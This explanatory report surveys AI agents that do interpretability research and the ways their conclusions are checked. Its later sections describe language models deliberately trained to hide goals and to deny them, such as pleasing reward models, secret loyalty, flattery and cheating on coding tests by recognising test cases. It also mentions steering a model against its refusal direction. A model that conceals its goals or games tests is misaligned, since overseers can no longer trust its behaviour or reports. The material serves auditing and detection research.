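# AI Agents That Do Interpretability Research, and How Their Findings Are Checked

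## What interpretability agents are and why they need checking

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computation. Until recently, human specialists did almost all of this work by hand. An interpretability agent is a language model that uses tools to do this research on another AI model, called the target model. It forms a hypothesis about how the target produces some behaviour, runs experiments on the target's internal computation, and uses the results to choose the next experiment. Eventually, it writes down a conclusion.

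Interpretability research exists because nobody designs the insides of a modern AI model. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Questioning a model can show that it has a capability, but can't show that a capability or hidden intention is absent, because the right question may never be asked. Researchers hope that looking inside the model will help in such cases, so mistakes about what it contains matter for safety as well as for science.

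### What there is to study inside a model

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of layers. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which every layer then updates. The numbers a model computes while processing an input are called its activations. Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) make the updates in each layer. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, while MLPs transform the information at each position separately. The individual units inside an MLP are called neurons. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so a researcher can isolate one component's contribution and study what it does.

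Early interpretability work studied neurons one at a time, but a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. One popular hypothesis is that this happens because models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity, usually spread over many neurons, that tends to respond to one recognisable concept.

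Researchers commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the target model's activations from a small number of directions. It approximates an activation vector h as Dz, where D is a dictionary of many more directions than h has dimensions, and z lists how strongly each direction is present. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Each direction in D is then a candidate feature, but it has no label, so somebody has to look at the texts that activate it and work out what it responds to. This is a lot of work, because sparse autoencoders produce hundreds of thousands of features per layer, according to Parkhamchuk and Payne in *Automating interpretability with agents*.

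A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. One well-studied circuit, found in small attention-only transformers, continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, the model should predict C. An early head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also carries information about B. When the model reaches the second B, a later head matches it to that information and retrieves C. Few circuits in larger models are this clear-cut. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, with other components handling edge cases or duplicating the circuit's work.

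### The tools an agent calls

An agent studies these objects by calling a few standard functions. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave the agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* three main functions: activation patching, attention patterns and the logit lens.

Activation patching measures a component's causal effect by replacing its output on one input with its output on another. For example, a competent model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right completion. The experimenter runs the model on both sentences, then reruns the first with one attention head's output replaced by its output from the second. If M is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", the head's effect is M(original run) − M(patched run), and a large drop in M means the head matters to the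 task.

Attention patterns are easier to get. They show how much weight a given head places on each earlier position from each position, which is useful for guessing what the head does but weak as proof. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from an intermediate layer, giving the words the model would predict if the computation stopped there. For example, given A B C A B, a twelve-layer model might first rank C among its top twenty candidates at layer 6 and rank it first only at the end. This shows what information could be extracted from the activations, but later layers may never use it.

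Many agents can also steer a model, which means adding a multiple of some direction to its activations while it runs and recording how the output changes. For example, researchers have found directions that make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Successful steering is good evidence that the direction influences the behaviour. But steering may change several features at once, or work through a route the model doesn't normally use, and Barez and colleagues caution against treating it as an explanation of the mechanism.

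### From labels to experiments

Researchers began automating interpretability because doing it by hand took too much expert time. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) observed that having people describe every neuron is extremely labour-intensive, even when the neurons are interpretable. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) sought an alternative to manual inspection because it scales badly to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

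The research behind that announcement, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), used one language model to label the neurons of another. They showed GPT-4 passages in which a given neuron of the older model GPT-2 was active and asked for a short explanation. Next they gave GPT-4 the explanation alone and had it predict the neuron's activations on text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is one-shot labelling: the language model receives fixed experimental results and gives an explanation, with no further experiments of its own. (The scoring step grades the label and asks nothing new of the neuron.)

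The method labeled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, too many for a team of people to label by hand. Most of the labels were poor. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got an explanation that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI described most of those neurons as not very interesting. Labeling soon became much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, later estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the model used, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

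Quality was harder to fix, because a one-shot labeller sees only which texts strongly activate a neuron. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might be preparing the model to capitalise the next word or keeping count of sentences, and the texts would look the same in either case. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the GPT-4 labels by checking whether a neuron activated on all and only the texts its label picked out, and by intervening on the neuron to see whether it played the causal role the label implied. Even the most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

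Newer pipelines still have the problem. Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed the first 50 labels that EleutherAI's tool produced for one layer of Gemma-2, a small Google model, and judged 19 (38%) to be failures. Seven didn't fit the range of texts the feature responds to. Another seven described the input when the feature was about the model's next word. Three were unclear or far too long, and two were simply wrong, such as the label "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". The 38% is a rough figure because the sample was small, came from one layer, and was judged by the researchers' own criteria. The kinds of failure are more informative, because a person would catch many of them by trying a few well-chosen inputs or by steering the feature, and a one-shot labeller can't run those tests.

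OpenAI's researchers got better scores when they asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and had it revise the explanation in light of them. They eventually wanted models to "form, test, and iterate on fully general hypotheses". In 2024, a system called MAIA did a version of this for neurons in vision models, choosing its own experiments and refining its hypotheses as results came in. Others have since built agents for language models. Haklay and colleagues' agent works out what each component of a known circuit does. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that tests competing explanations of a feature against each other using targeted prompts. *Mechanist* (2026) automates more of the process. A person supplies a topic, and a team of agents proposes the hypotheses, runs experiments from a library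 of 32 interpretability methods and verifies the results. Other agents of this kind, called auditing agents, search a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents give better explanations. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report an improvement over one-shot labels, but Haklay et al. and Parkhamchuk and Payne each found that their agents did about as well as a one-shot baseline. Differences in how each group scored the answers may explain part of the disagreement.

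### A different meaning of "agentic interpretability"

The term "agentic interpretability" already has a meaning different from the subject of this report. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, use it for a multi-turn conversation in which a model helps a person understand that same model. The model keeps track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and adjusts its explanations to fit. The conversation succeeds if the person comes to understand better how the model works. In one of their hypothetical examples, a chess model teaches a player a concept no human has yet grasped, using puzzles just beyond the player's current level.

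An interpretability agent doesn't need a student, and it usually doesn't need cooperation from the model it studies. It works on the model's activations from outside, which makes it closer to what Kim and colleagues call "inspective" methods, which open the black box. The difference matters most when a model might be deceptive. Kim and colleagues accept that their conversational approach could miss important behaviour in a model that misleads its user, and they think inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. They also imagine a hybrid, in which researchers talk to a model while altering its internals and watch for explanations that don't match the changes.

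### Why the work suits automation and the checking does not

Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, has called interpretability "a dream problem for research agents". In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) points out that nearly every experiment runs on a computer, with no laboratory or human subjects, and that the software toolkits already exist. Many claims can also be tested causally. If an agent reports that a component drives a behaviour, anyone with the model can remove the component and check whether the behaviour changes. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) add in *The Story is Not the Science* that the field's methods follow fairly standard patterns, which makes it easier to find the step where a study went wrong.

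Agents have a few advantages. Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers use agents daily, points out in *You and Your Research Agent* that several agents can work on one open question at once. If they take different routes, only one has to find something, and if they all reach the same answer, that counts as a kind of replication. Agents' broad knowledge also helps. In an early test, Goodfire gave its agent a model trained on DNA, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. The agent found a feature that responds to ribosomal RNA, the same one human researchers had already reported in their paper on the model.

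That result was easy to judge because the answer had already been published, which is usually not the case. A coding agent can keep working until its tests pass, but Goodfire's researchers found no equivalent signal in research for when an experiment is finished, when to accept a null result, or when a number is too good to be true. Human researchers learn to judge these things from experience and have trouble writing down how.

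Causal tests help with this less than the "dream problem" description suggests. Patching can show that an attention head matters to a task without showing that the agent's description of the head is correct, because several different descriptions may predict the same drop in performance. Haklay and colleagues also note that agents' answers are open-ended and can change considerably from one run to the next, and that two valid explanations may differ only in how abstractly they describe the same thing. A causal test is also useful only if the agent ran it. In one case Tan describes, the agent's "validation" step ran no experiment and only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had started with.

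A reader couldn't spot that from the finished write-up, so a serious check means opening the code and running it. Bai and colleagues had human experts do this for 30 pieces of interpretability research, which took 2.2 hours each on average, or about 66 hours in total. Tan thinks that by 2025 the bottleneck had already moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produce. Goodfire says much the same of its own work and calls the backlog of agent-produced results that no person has checked "validation debt". The company considers this debt a fairly minor problem for experiments, since an unread result doesn't stop anyone from pursuing a related question. That seems right only until someone builds on the unread result.

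Anyone who wants to rely on an agent's conclusion therefore has to ask whether it is true of the target model and what evidence would settle that. They also have to choose whether to check it against an answer known in advance, run a further experiment on the target, or have another AI agent or a person review it. Finally, they have to ask whether checking can keep up, since a laboratory can run as many agents in parallel as it can pay for, but its reviewers still need a couple of hours for each result.

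## How an interpretability agent runs an investigation

A language model can only read and write, so researchers connect it to software that runs its experiments on another model. They start with a long prompt that sets the task, identifies the part of the target model to study and describes the available tools. The agent requests each experiment, usually by writing a few lines of Python, and the software runs the code and adds the output to the conversation. The agent then revises its hypotheses and requests another experiment, until it decides it has an answer or reaches a limit.

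People write the prompt and the tools, but the agent usually picks the test inputs, interprets the outputs and decides when it has enough evidence. A poor choice at any of these points can change the conclusion without producing an error message.

### MAIA

MAIA, an agent that studies vision models, set the pattern for later systems. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built it from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They gave it a function that returns a chosen neuron's activation for each image, with a map of the regions that caused it. MAIA can also retrieve the 15 images from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, that activate the neuron most. It can generate new images from a text description and edit them, for example by replacing a dog with a cat. Because MAIA writes programs, it can combine several of these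 steps in one experiment.

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an article from MIT CSAIL, the lab that developed MAIA, describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. The images that activated the neuron most showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of their chins and necks, so it might have been responding to facial expressions, chins or neckties. MAIA tested each possibility with generated and edited images, and found that adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the neuron's response.

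Rott Shaham and colleagues worried that MAIA's hypotheses would bias how it interpreted images, so they let it request descriptions from a new instance of GPT-4V that had no access to the earlier experiments. But MAIA chooses when to use this tool, and it tended to do so after a hypothesis had failed or when the images were complicated, so a wrong hypothesis that seems to fit the results may never be checked this way.

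One line of MAIA's prompt may make this worse. It tells MAIA to update its hypotheses only if the new images activate the neuron more strongly than those in previous experiments. If MAIA thinks a neuron responds to dogs, a picture of a dog that produces almost no activation is a useful counterexample, but read literally, the rule means MAIA shouldn't revise its hypothesis in response.

MAIA's image tools also limit its accuracy. The editor sometimes fails at unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and MAIA may then draw conclusions from an image that doesn't match its request. Its descriptions improved when Rott Shaham and colleagues switched to a better image generator, so some of its errors came from the old one.

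Other researchers have kept MAIA's interface but loosened its constraints. MAIA had to write each experiment as a single function, whereas the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) can write several blocks of code per experiment and reuse variables from earlier ones.

### An agent for analysing circuits

The agent that Haklay and colleagues built in 2026 takes a circuit that human researchers have already found and explains its components one at a time. It runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and receives the component to study, the token position that matters and 20 example prompts for the task. Before it requests anything, it also receives attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten of the prompts.

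In each round, the agent analyses the latest results, states three to five hypotheses that could explain them (the system prompt allows as few as two), and chooses the next experiments, giving a reason for each. It has the three main tools and a fourth that lists the position of every token in a prompt. The fourth is useful because the other tools must be given the position of the token to examine.

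Haklay and colleagues give their agent less freedom than MAIA had. It must run patching experiments rather than rely only on attention patterns and the logit lens. It must try new prompts as well as the ones supplied, and it must not invent experimental results. They also explain in the agent's instructions how to read the less obvious patching results. If the probability of the correct word rises, the component was lowering it. If the probability doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the component may be irrelevant or the two inputs may contain the same information, so the agent should try other inputs.

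The run stops when the agent returns a final hypothesis without requesting another experiment. The agent analysed every component in six circuits three times, making 6,382 tool calls in total. It averaged 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

In a second stage, Claude reads the agent's final descriptions and evidence summaries, one token position at a time, and clusters the components by function. It runs no new experiments, so it cannot detect errors in the descriptions. It must also assign every component to a cluster, even if the component's role remains unclear.

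### One attention head from start to finish

Haklay and colleagues give an example from the Mary-and-John task ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to") in GPT-2 small. The component is head 9 in layer 9 (9.9). The published human analysis calls 9.9 a "name mover" because, at the final "to", it attends to the recipient's name and copies it as the prediction. Other heads detect that "John" appears twice and steer the name movers away from it. Claude Opus 4.1 can recite much of this analysis from memory, so the example is better evidence of how the agent works than of what it can discover.

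In the initial results, the head put 0.81 of its attention at the final "to" on "Joseph" when Gregory was the giver, and 0.87 on "Ryan" when Kenneth was. The logit lens showed that the head's output promoted the name it attended to, often with a probability above 0.9.

The agent proposed five explanations. The head might pick out the recipient after a verb of giving, or whoever isn't acting, whatever the verb. It might pick out the first person named in "X and Y", provided that person isn't the subject. It might simply attend to certain positions early in the sentence. Or it might combine the meaning of giving with the grammar of a phrase that ends in "to". All five predict "Mary" in the original sentence, so the agent had to write sentences for which their predictions would differ.

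| Sentence the agent wrote | What it changes | What it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" | Nobody gives anything | If the head attends to "Michael", it doesn't need a verb of giving, and it doesn't always choose the first name |
| "Jennifer and Stephen went to the station. Stephen gave a necklace to" | The order of the names | A rule based on position, but only by comparison with a sentence in which the first person gives |
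| "Mark wrote and James read the letter, Mark then handed it to" | Both people act | If the head attends to "James", it isn't looking for someone who has done nothing |
| "David and Lisa met David's friend. Lisa gave" | Both names appear twice | If the head attends to "David", it isn't just avoiding repeated names |
| "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to" | There are no people | If the head stops working, grammatical roles alone can't explain it |

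The agent also planned a test with three people and a patching experiment that would replace the head's output with its output from a sentence where it attended to someone else.

After further rounds, the agent concluded that the head identifies human recipients. When "to" follows an action verb, the head attends to the named person who isn't acting and promotes that name. It typically gives the name between 0.7 and 0.95 of its attention, and disabling the head lowers the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16. The agent's description is close to the human one.

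The company sentence illustrates why the loop is useful. The agent wrote it to confirm that the head follows grammatical roles, but the final hypothesis is that the head fails with companies and other non-human nouns. The agent seems to have changed its explanation because a test contradicted it.

Some of the other tests are weaker than their stated purposes suggest. In both sentences the agent wrote to check name order, the first person is still the recipient, so a head that always chose the first name would pass. The agent may also have measured the head's attention at the wrong token, though it had a tool for looking up token positions. It checked token 10 both in the sentence about Sarah and in a similar one, "Robert and Lisa entered the room. Robert looked at". Sarah's sentence is one word longer, so token 10 can't be the last word of both unless a name splits into two tokens.

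A larger problem is that none of the agent's five hypotheses mentions repetition, which is the basis of the human analysis. In the original sentence, John is both the giver and the person whose name appears twice, so "avoid the person acting" and "avoid the repeated name" make the same prediction. Most of the agent's test sentences repeat the actor's name too, although the one about David and Lisa helps a little to separate the two explanations. A cleaner test would have a third person do the giving, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". Anna is the actor but her name appears only once, so the head should ignore her only if it avoids the person acting.

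The final write-up also contains two findings that are hard to reconcile. The agent concluded that the head carries information about position, not identity, because patching in the head's output from another sentence didn't transfer that sentence's name. Yet the logit lens gave the attended name a probability near 1, which suggests that the output does contain the name. Perhaps the circuit's other name movers kept supplying the original name during the patching test. Haklay and colleagues print the first round and the final hypothesis without the results in between, so a reader would have to rerun the experiment to check this. The agent also says that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments could test.

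### InterpAgent

Haklay and colleagues' agent has to be told which component to study. InterpAgent, built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, can start from a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text". A supervisor agent passes the request to FeatureFinder, which looks for candidate features, and then to FeatureExplainer, which works out what those features respond to.

FeatureFinder needs labeled sets of prompts, such as Spanish and French. It records how strongly every feature responds to each prompt and clusters prompts with similar activations. Then, for each feature, it tests whether activations are higher in one group than in the rest. The test is rank-based, so a few extreme values can't dominate it. Because thousands of tests would produce many false positives, FeatureFinder applies a correction and discards features with small effects.

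A language model then screens the candidates left after the statistical step. It kept 18 of 2,453 candidates for Romance languages and 6 of 3,394 for Semitic languages. A reviewer who checked only the statistics would miss the model's judgements, which removed more than 99% of these candidates.

The choice of prompts also determines what FeatureFinder can find. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando applied it to a small model trained on Python code, where human researchers had already identified four neurons involved in closing quotation marks. FeatureFinder found two of the four in under two minutes, while the human analysis took about a day. One of the two it missed responds equally to single and double quotes, and it looked useless because the prompts treated these as separate categories.

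FeatureExplainer takes a candidate feature and a starting hypothesis. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs them all through the target model. It then scores the hypothesis on seven metrics.

| Metric | How InterpAgent calculates it |
|---|---|
| Detection F1 | A language model uses the hypothesis to sort examples into activating and non-activating; the score combines precision and recall |
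| Fuzzing F1 | The system highlights one or two random words in activating examples; the score is how often a language model agrees that they caused the activation |
| Surprisal AUROC | A language model rates how well each example fits the hypothesis; the score is based on the gap between activating and non-activating examples |
| Embedding similarity | A text-similarity model compares the hypothesis with activating and non-activating examples |
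| p-value | A t-test estimates how easily chance could produce the difference in activation between the two sets |
| Cohen's d | The difference in mean activation, divided by the standard deviation |
| Judge coherence | A language model rates from 0 to 10 how well the hypothesis fits the strongest examples |

InterpAgent ranks the competing hypotheses on each of seven metrics and averages the ranks. The average for a hypothesis h is r̄(h) = (1/7) Σ rₘ(h), where rₘ(h) is its rank on metric m, and the lowest average is best. The agent then looks at where the leading hypothesis did worst and writes new versions of it. For example, a poor detection score suggests that the description is too broad. If two quite different hypotheses do about equally well, InterpAgent reports both and flags the feature as responding to more than one concept.

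Weighting the metrics equally matters because four of the seven depend on a language model's judgment and two others measure the same gap in activation. The fuzzing score also looks questionable, since a precise hypothesis should often lead the language model to reject words highlighted at random. Steering is optional and doesn't count towards the ranking by default.

For one feature, the choice of metrics determined which label came first. "Coding snippets and equations" had an average rank of 2.29, narrowly ahead of "Terms related to medical research and methodologies" at 2.57. The coding label had a much larger effect on activation, with a Cohen's d of 13.07 against 0.99, but the judge model preferred the medical label, which would have come first without the two activation statistics. InterpAgent sensibly flagged the feature, whereas reporting only the top label would have hidden the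 disagreement.

The reported improvement over one-shot labels depends on the same ranking. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each one-shot label with four refined versions. A refined version came first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, but the expected rate would be 80% if all five labels were equally good. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label came first for 37% of features, more often than any single refined version. These results therefore don't show that a typical refined label is better than the one-shot label.

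The evidence for refinement is more convincing in some individual cases. For one feature, the one-shot label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting but didn't mention that the text was informal French. All four refined labels mentioned French. The best of them predicted the feature's activations well (d = 2.53), while the original didn't predict them at all (d = 0). Refinement took 13 language-model calls per feature instead of one, at a cost of $0.006 with GPT-4o mini, so the extra testing is cheap, though it may help only some of the time.

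### Deciding when to stop

MAIA is prompted to continue until it has proved or disproved all its hypotheses, but MAIA decides what counts as proof. In one case, it generated an underwater image that activated a neuron more than any of the real photographs had. It then stopped and gave the neuron a label specific to that image, without testing whether something more general was responsible. Human experts using the same tools had a median of 7 interactions per neuron but took as many as 39 on difficult ones, so a good stopping rule has to allow for both short and long investigations.

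A fixed limit on rounds prevents endless runs, but reaching it doesn't mean the answer is ready. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses MAIA to label visual concepts, prompts MAIA to conclude after 25 rounds. The final table may not show whether MAIA gave a label because it was confident or because it had run out of rounds.

InterpAgent has a more explicit stopping rule. It stops early if the same hypothesis stays on top, its average rank improves by less than 0.5 and new test prompts reveal no further counterexamples. Otherwise it runs until it uses up a fixed budget, such as five rounds. FeatureExplainer's system prompt also sets targets of 80% accuracy on the test prompts and 85% confidence. These targets are less objective than they look. A language model writes the test prompts, and the investigation will end sooner if they are easy. Another call to a language model supplies the confidence figure.

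A stopping rule can also build in a default answer. In another experiment, MAIA examined 50 neurons in a dog-breed classifier to find those that recognised a breed and not its usual background. Rott Shaham and colleagues wanted to keep only reliable neurons, so they told MAIA to lean towards labelling a neuron "spurious" when unsure. MAIA kept 22, and a classifier using only those reached 84% accuracy on dogs with unfamiliar backgrounds, up from 73% for the original model. But a "spurious" label sometimes means only that MAIA couldn't tell, which matters to anyone reusing the labels.

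### What a reviewer has to work with

MAIA chooses what to record in its experiment log, and its later experiments can use only the results recorded there. If it records mainly the images that support its hypothesis, it will then reason from a biased sample. The project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), links to a browser with full experiment logs, so reviewers can see more than the final label.

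Haklay and colleagues' format makes the agent's reasoning easier to follow. The agent has to write down its current hypotheses in each round and the purpose of each experiment, so a reviewer can compare a test's purpose with what it could show. This comparison exposes the problem with the name-order test, which the short summary of evidence in the final hypothesis wouldn't reveal.

For each feature, InterpAgent saves a file containing every hypothesis, the test results and the criticisms that led to revisions. It also adds a row to a summary table with only the feature's identifier, explanation and confidence score. A busy reviewer will probably start with the table, which doesn't show whether an explanation barely beat its rival.

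The record can also have gaps. Before testing a feature, FeatureExplainer asks a language model whether the feature relates to any of the topics under study, and drops it if it doesn't. It saves a note of the rejection, but an optional setting also deletes the feature from the results tables. With that setting on, someone working from the tables would see only features that fitted the topics, and might think the search had been more successful than it was.

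Researchers sometimes deliberately withhold details of an investigation. In a safety demonstration, InterpAgent found a direction linked to refusing a request about explosives. Steering against it made the target model less likely to refuse that request, but the model still refused an unrelated illicit one. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando withheld the feature's identifier and the steering recipe because they didn't want to publish a way around the model's safeguards. This was reasonable, but it prevents outside reviewers from repeating the experiment exactly.

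These differences make it hard to compare agents' work. Xiaoyan Bai observes that some agents write paper-style reports while others leave a code repository or scattered scripts, so it can be hard to tell whether two agents have reached the same finding. Tan proposes that every interpretability agent provide its code, its findings and its plan. The plan is the part most often missing, and it would let a reviewer see when an agent skipped a test it had planned to run.

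## Auditing agents tested on models with planted behaviours

An agent that explains the Mary-and-John circuit may be reproducing the published analysis from its training data. A fairer test needs an answer that the graders know but that isn't available to the agent. Researchers can create one by training an unusual behaviour into a model and asking an agent to find it, which they call an auditing game. One team trains the target model and keeps its method secret, an auditor investigates the finished model, and the first team grades the auditor's report.

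### A model with a known hidden goal

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that the company ran with four teams of human researchers. The planted goal involved reward models, which learn to imitate human judgement and score a chatbot's answers during training, so the chatbot learns to give answers that score well.

The researchers who built the target made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They used documents written for the purpose to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that these errors were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it hadn't been trained to exploit. These behaviours have nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models favour them, so this is good evidence that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models.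 Finally, the researchers trained it never to admit this goal.

The test on errors the model had not practised matters because the auditors' scores are valid only if the answer key is correct. If training had produced 47 separate habits and no general goal, an auditor who reported the goal would have been wrong about the model and still received full marks.

Three of the four teams found the goal. Their key step was finding the small part of the training data that described the fictional errors. The fourth team, the only one without access to the data, failed. In the fastest case, one researcher took 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model prompts about AI systems with concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until one pointed to reward-model errors.

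Anthropic later found that a semantic search of the training data (a search by meaning), with the same prompt as the query, worked just as well. The sparse autoencoder had an advantage in a different test, where the model put chocolate in an omelette. A search using the recipe returned only other recipes, but the autoencoder's active features included some for reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. Search couldn't provide this causal evidence, although a team could have won the game without the autoencoder.

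Games with human auditors are hard to repeat because skilled auditors are scarce and nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer. Four teams are too few to show which tools help.

### Anthropic's three agents

An agent can play the same auditing game many times, starting each run with no memory of the last. In July 2025, Anthropic used this to test three agents, each built for a different part of an audit.

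The investigator agent played the hidden-goal game. It could talk to the target, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used these tools to find signs that the target recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this with further tests. To win, the agent had to identify the goal behind such habits, as well as the habits themselves. It did so in 13% of runs under realistic conditions.

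The investigator often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Anthropic addressed this by running many investigators in parallel and having an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate from 13% to 42%, though 13% is still the relevant figure for a single investigator's report. Several runs are more likely than one to include the right idea because runs that start from the same point can still fixate on different ideas. If each run independently succeeds with probability 0.13, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is 1 − 0.87ⁿ, or 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. An outer agent that only chose among finished reports couldn't beat those figures, and would fall short of them whenever it failed to recognise the correct report or the runs all made the same mistake.

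The evaluation agent takes a description of a behaviour and builds a test to measure how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, which a human tester would also be most likely to miss.

The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations with the target in parallel and looks for concerning behaviour. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many other suspicious transcripts that a person had to read, so the score depends partly on human review. Anthropic used the agent in the safety assessment of Claude 4, where there was no list of planted behaviours to check its findings against.

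### AuditBench

Success with one hidden goal may not carry over to others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained each behaviour into four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using a different method for each copy, which gave 56 target models.

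The four ways combine two methods of planting a behaviour with two methods of hiding it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 documents that describe it, written as reports of fictional evaluations. They then hid it by training the model on rewritten answers in which it doesn't confess. A stronger version, called KTO, also uses the model's earlier confessions as examples to avoid. They report that before the training to hide the behaviour, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%, respectively.

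The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, given instructions and tools. Other groups have trained auditors by reinforcement learning. The auditor investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses. A judge model counts the run as a success if any guess matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested chat alone and chat with each of 12 tools, running each setup 16 times on every target, for 11,648 runs in total.

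| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent writes system prompts and holds conversations | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes many pieces of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | A helper model gets the target to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | A helper model writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
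| The same three without a helper | The agent has to write the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads the findings of Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool steers the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools take the target out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it has learned to hide the planted behaviour. None of them examines the target's internals. One planted behaviour, for example, was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the target wrote the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, because such users had appeared in its training. The agent then compared how the target treated users from different companies and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how it had been planted. The agent rarely found it with chat alone.

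Some of this success probably depends on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Using text completion, agents found 83–87% of the behaviours in models trained on documents, and a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce those documents when asked to continue a text. The gains were much smaller in models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared with KTO.

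Tools that read or change the target's internals helped only on the easiest targets. On models trained on documents without KTO, the average success rate was 46.9% with these five tools, against 40.2% with chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations without KTO. On models trained with KTO, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained ones. The most useful tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a form of steering based on confessions. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little overall.

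One of the exceptions was a target that opposed AI regulation. After seeing sparse-autoencoder features about AI governance, the agent asked about policy, and its success rate rose from 1 run in 16 to 8. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling, which doesn't use the model's internals, so the agent didn't need access to them to find this behaviour.

### Why good evidence doesn't always help the agent

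Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, asking a judge model whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and found several causes in the transcripts.

The agent often barely used the tool, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used it at all. When it had prefilling, it tended to start the target's answer with words the target would probably have chosen anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling. The helper models fix this by generating varied inputs automatically, which explains most of the difference between the scaffolded and unscaffolded rows in the table.

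Other tools distracted the agent. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. It found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 using chat alone. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

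Sometimes the agent had relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. One target cheated on programming tasks by writing code that recognised the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never looked for the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a target that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent wrongly reported sycophancy.

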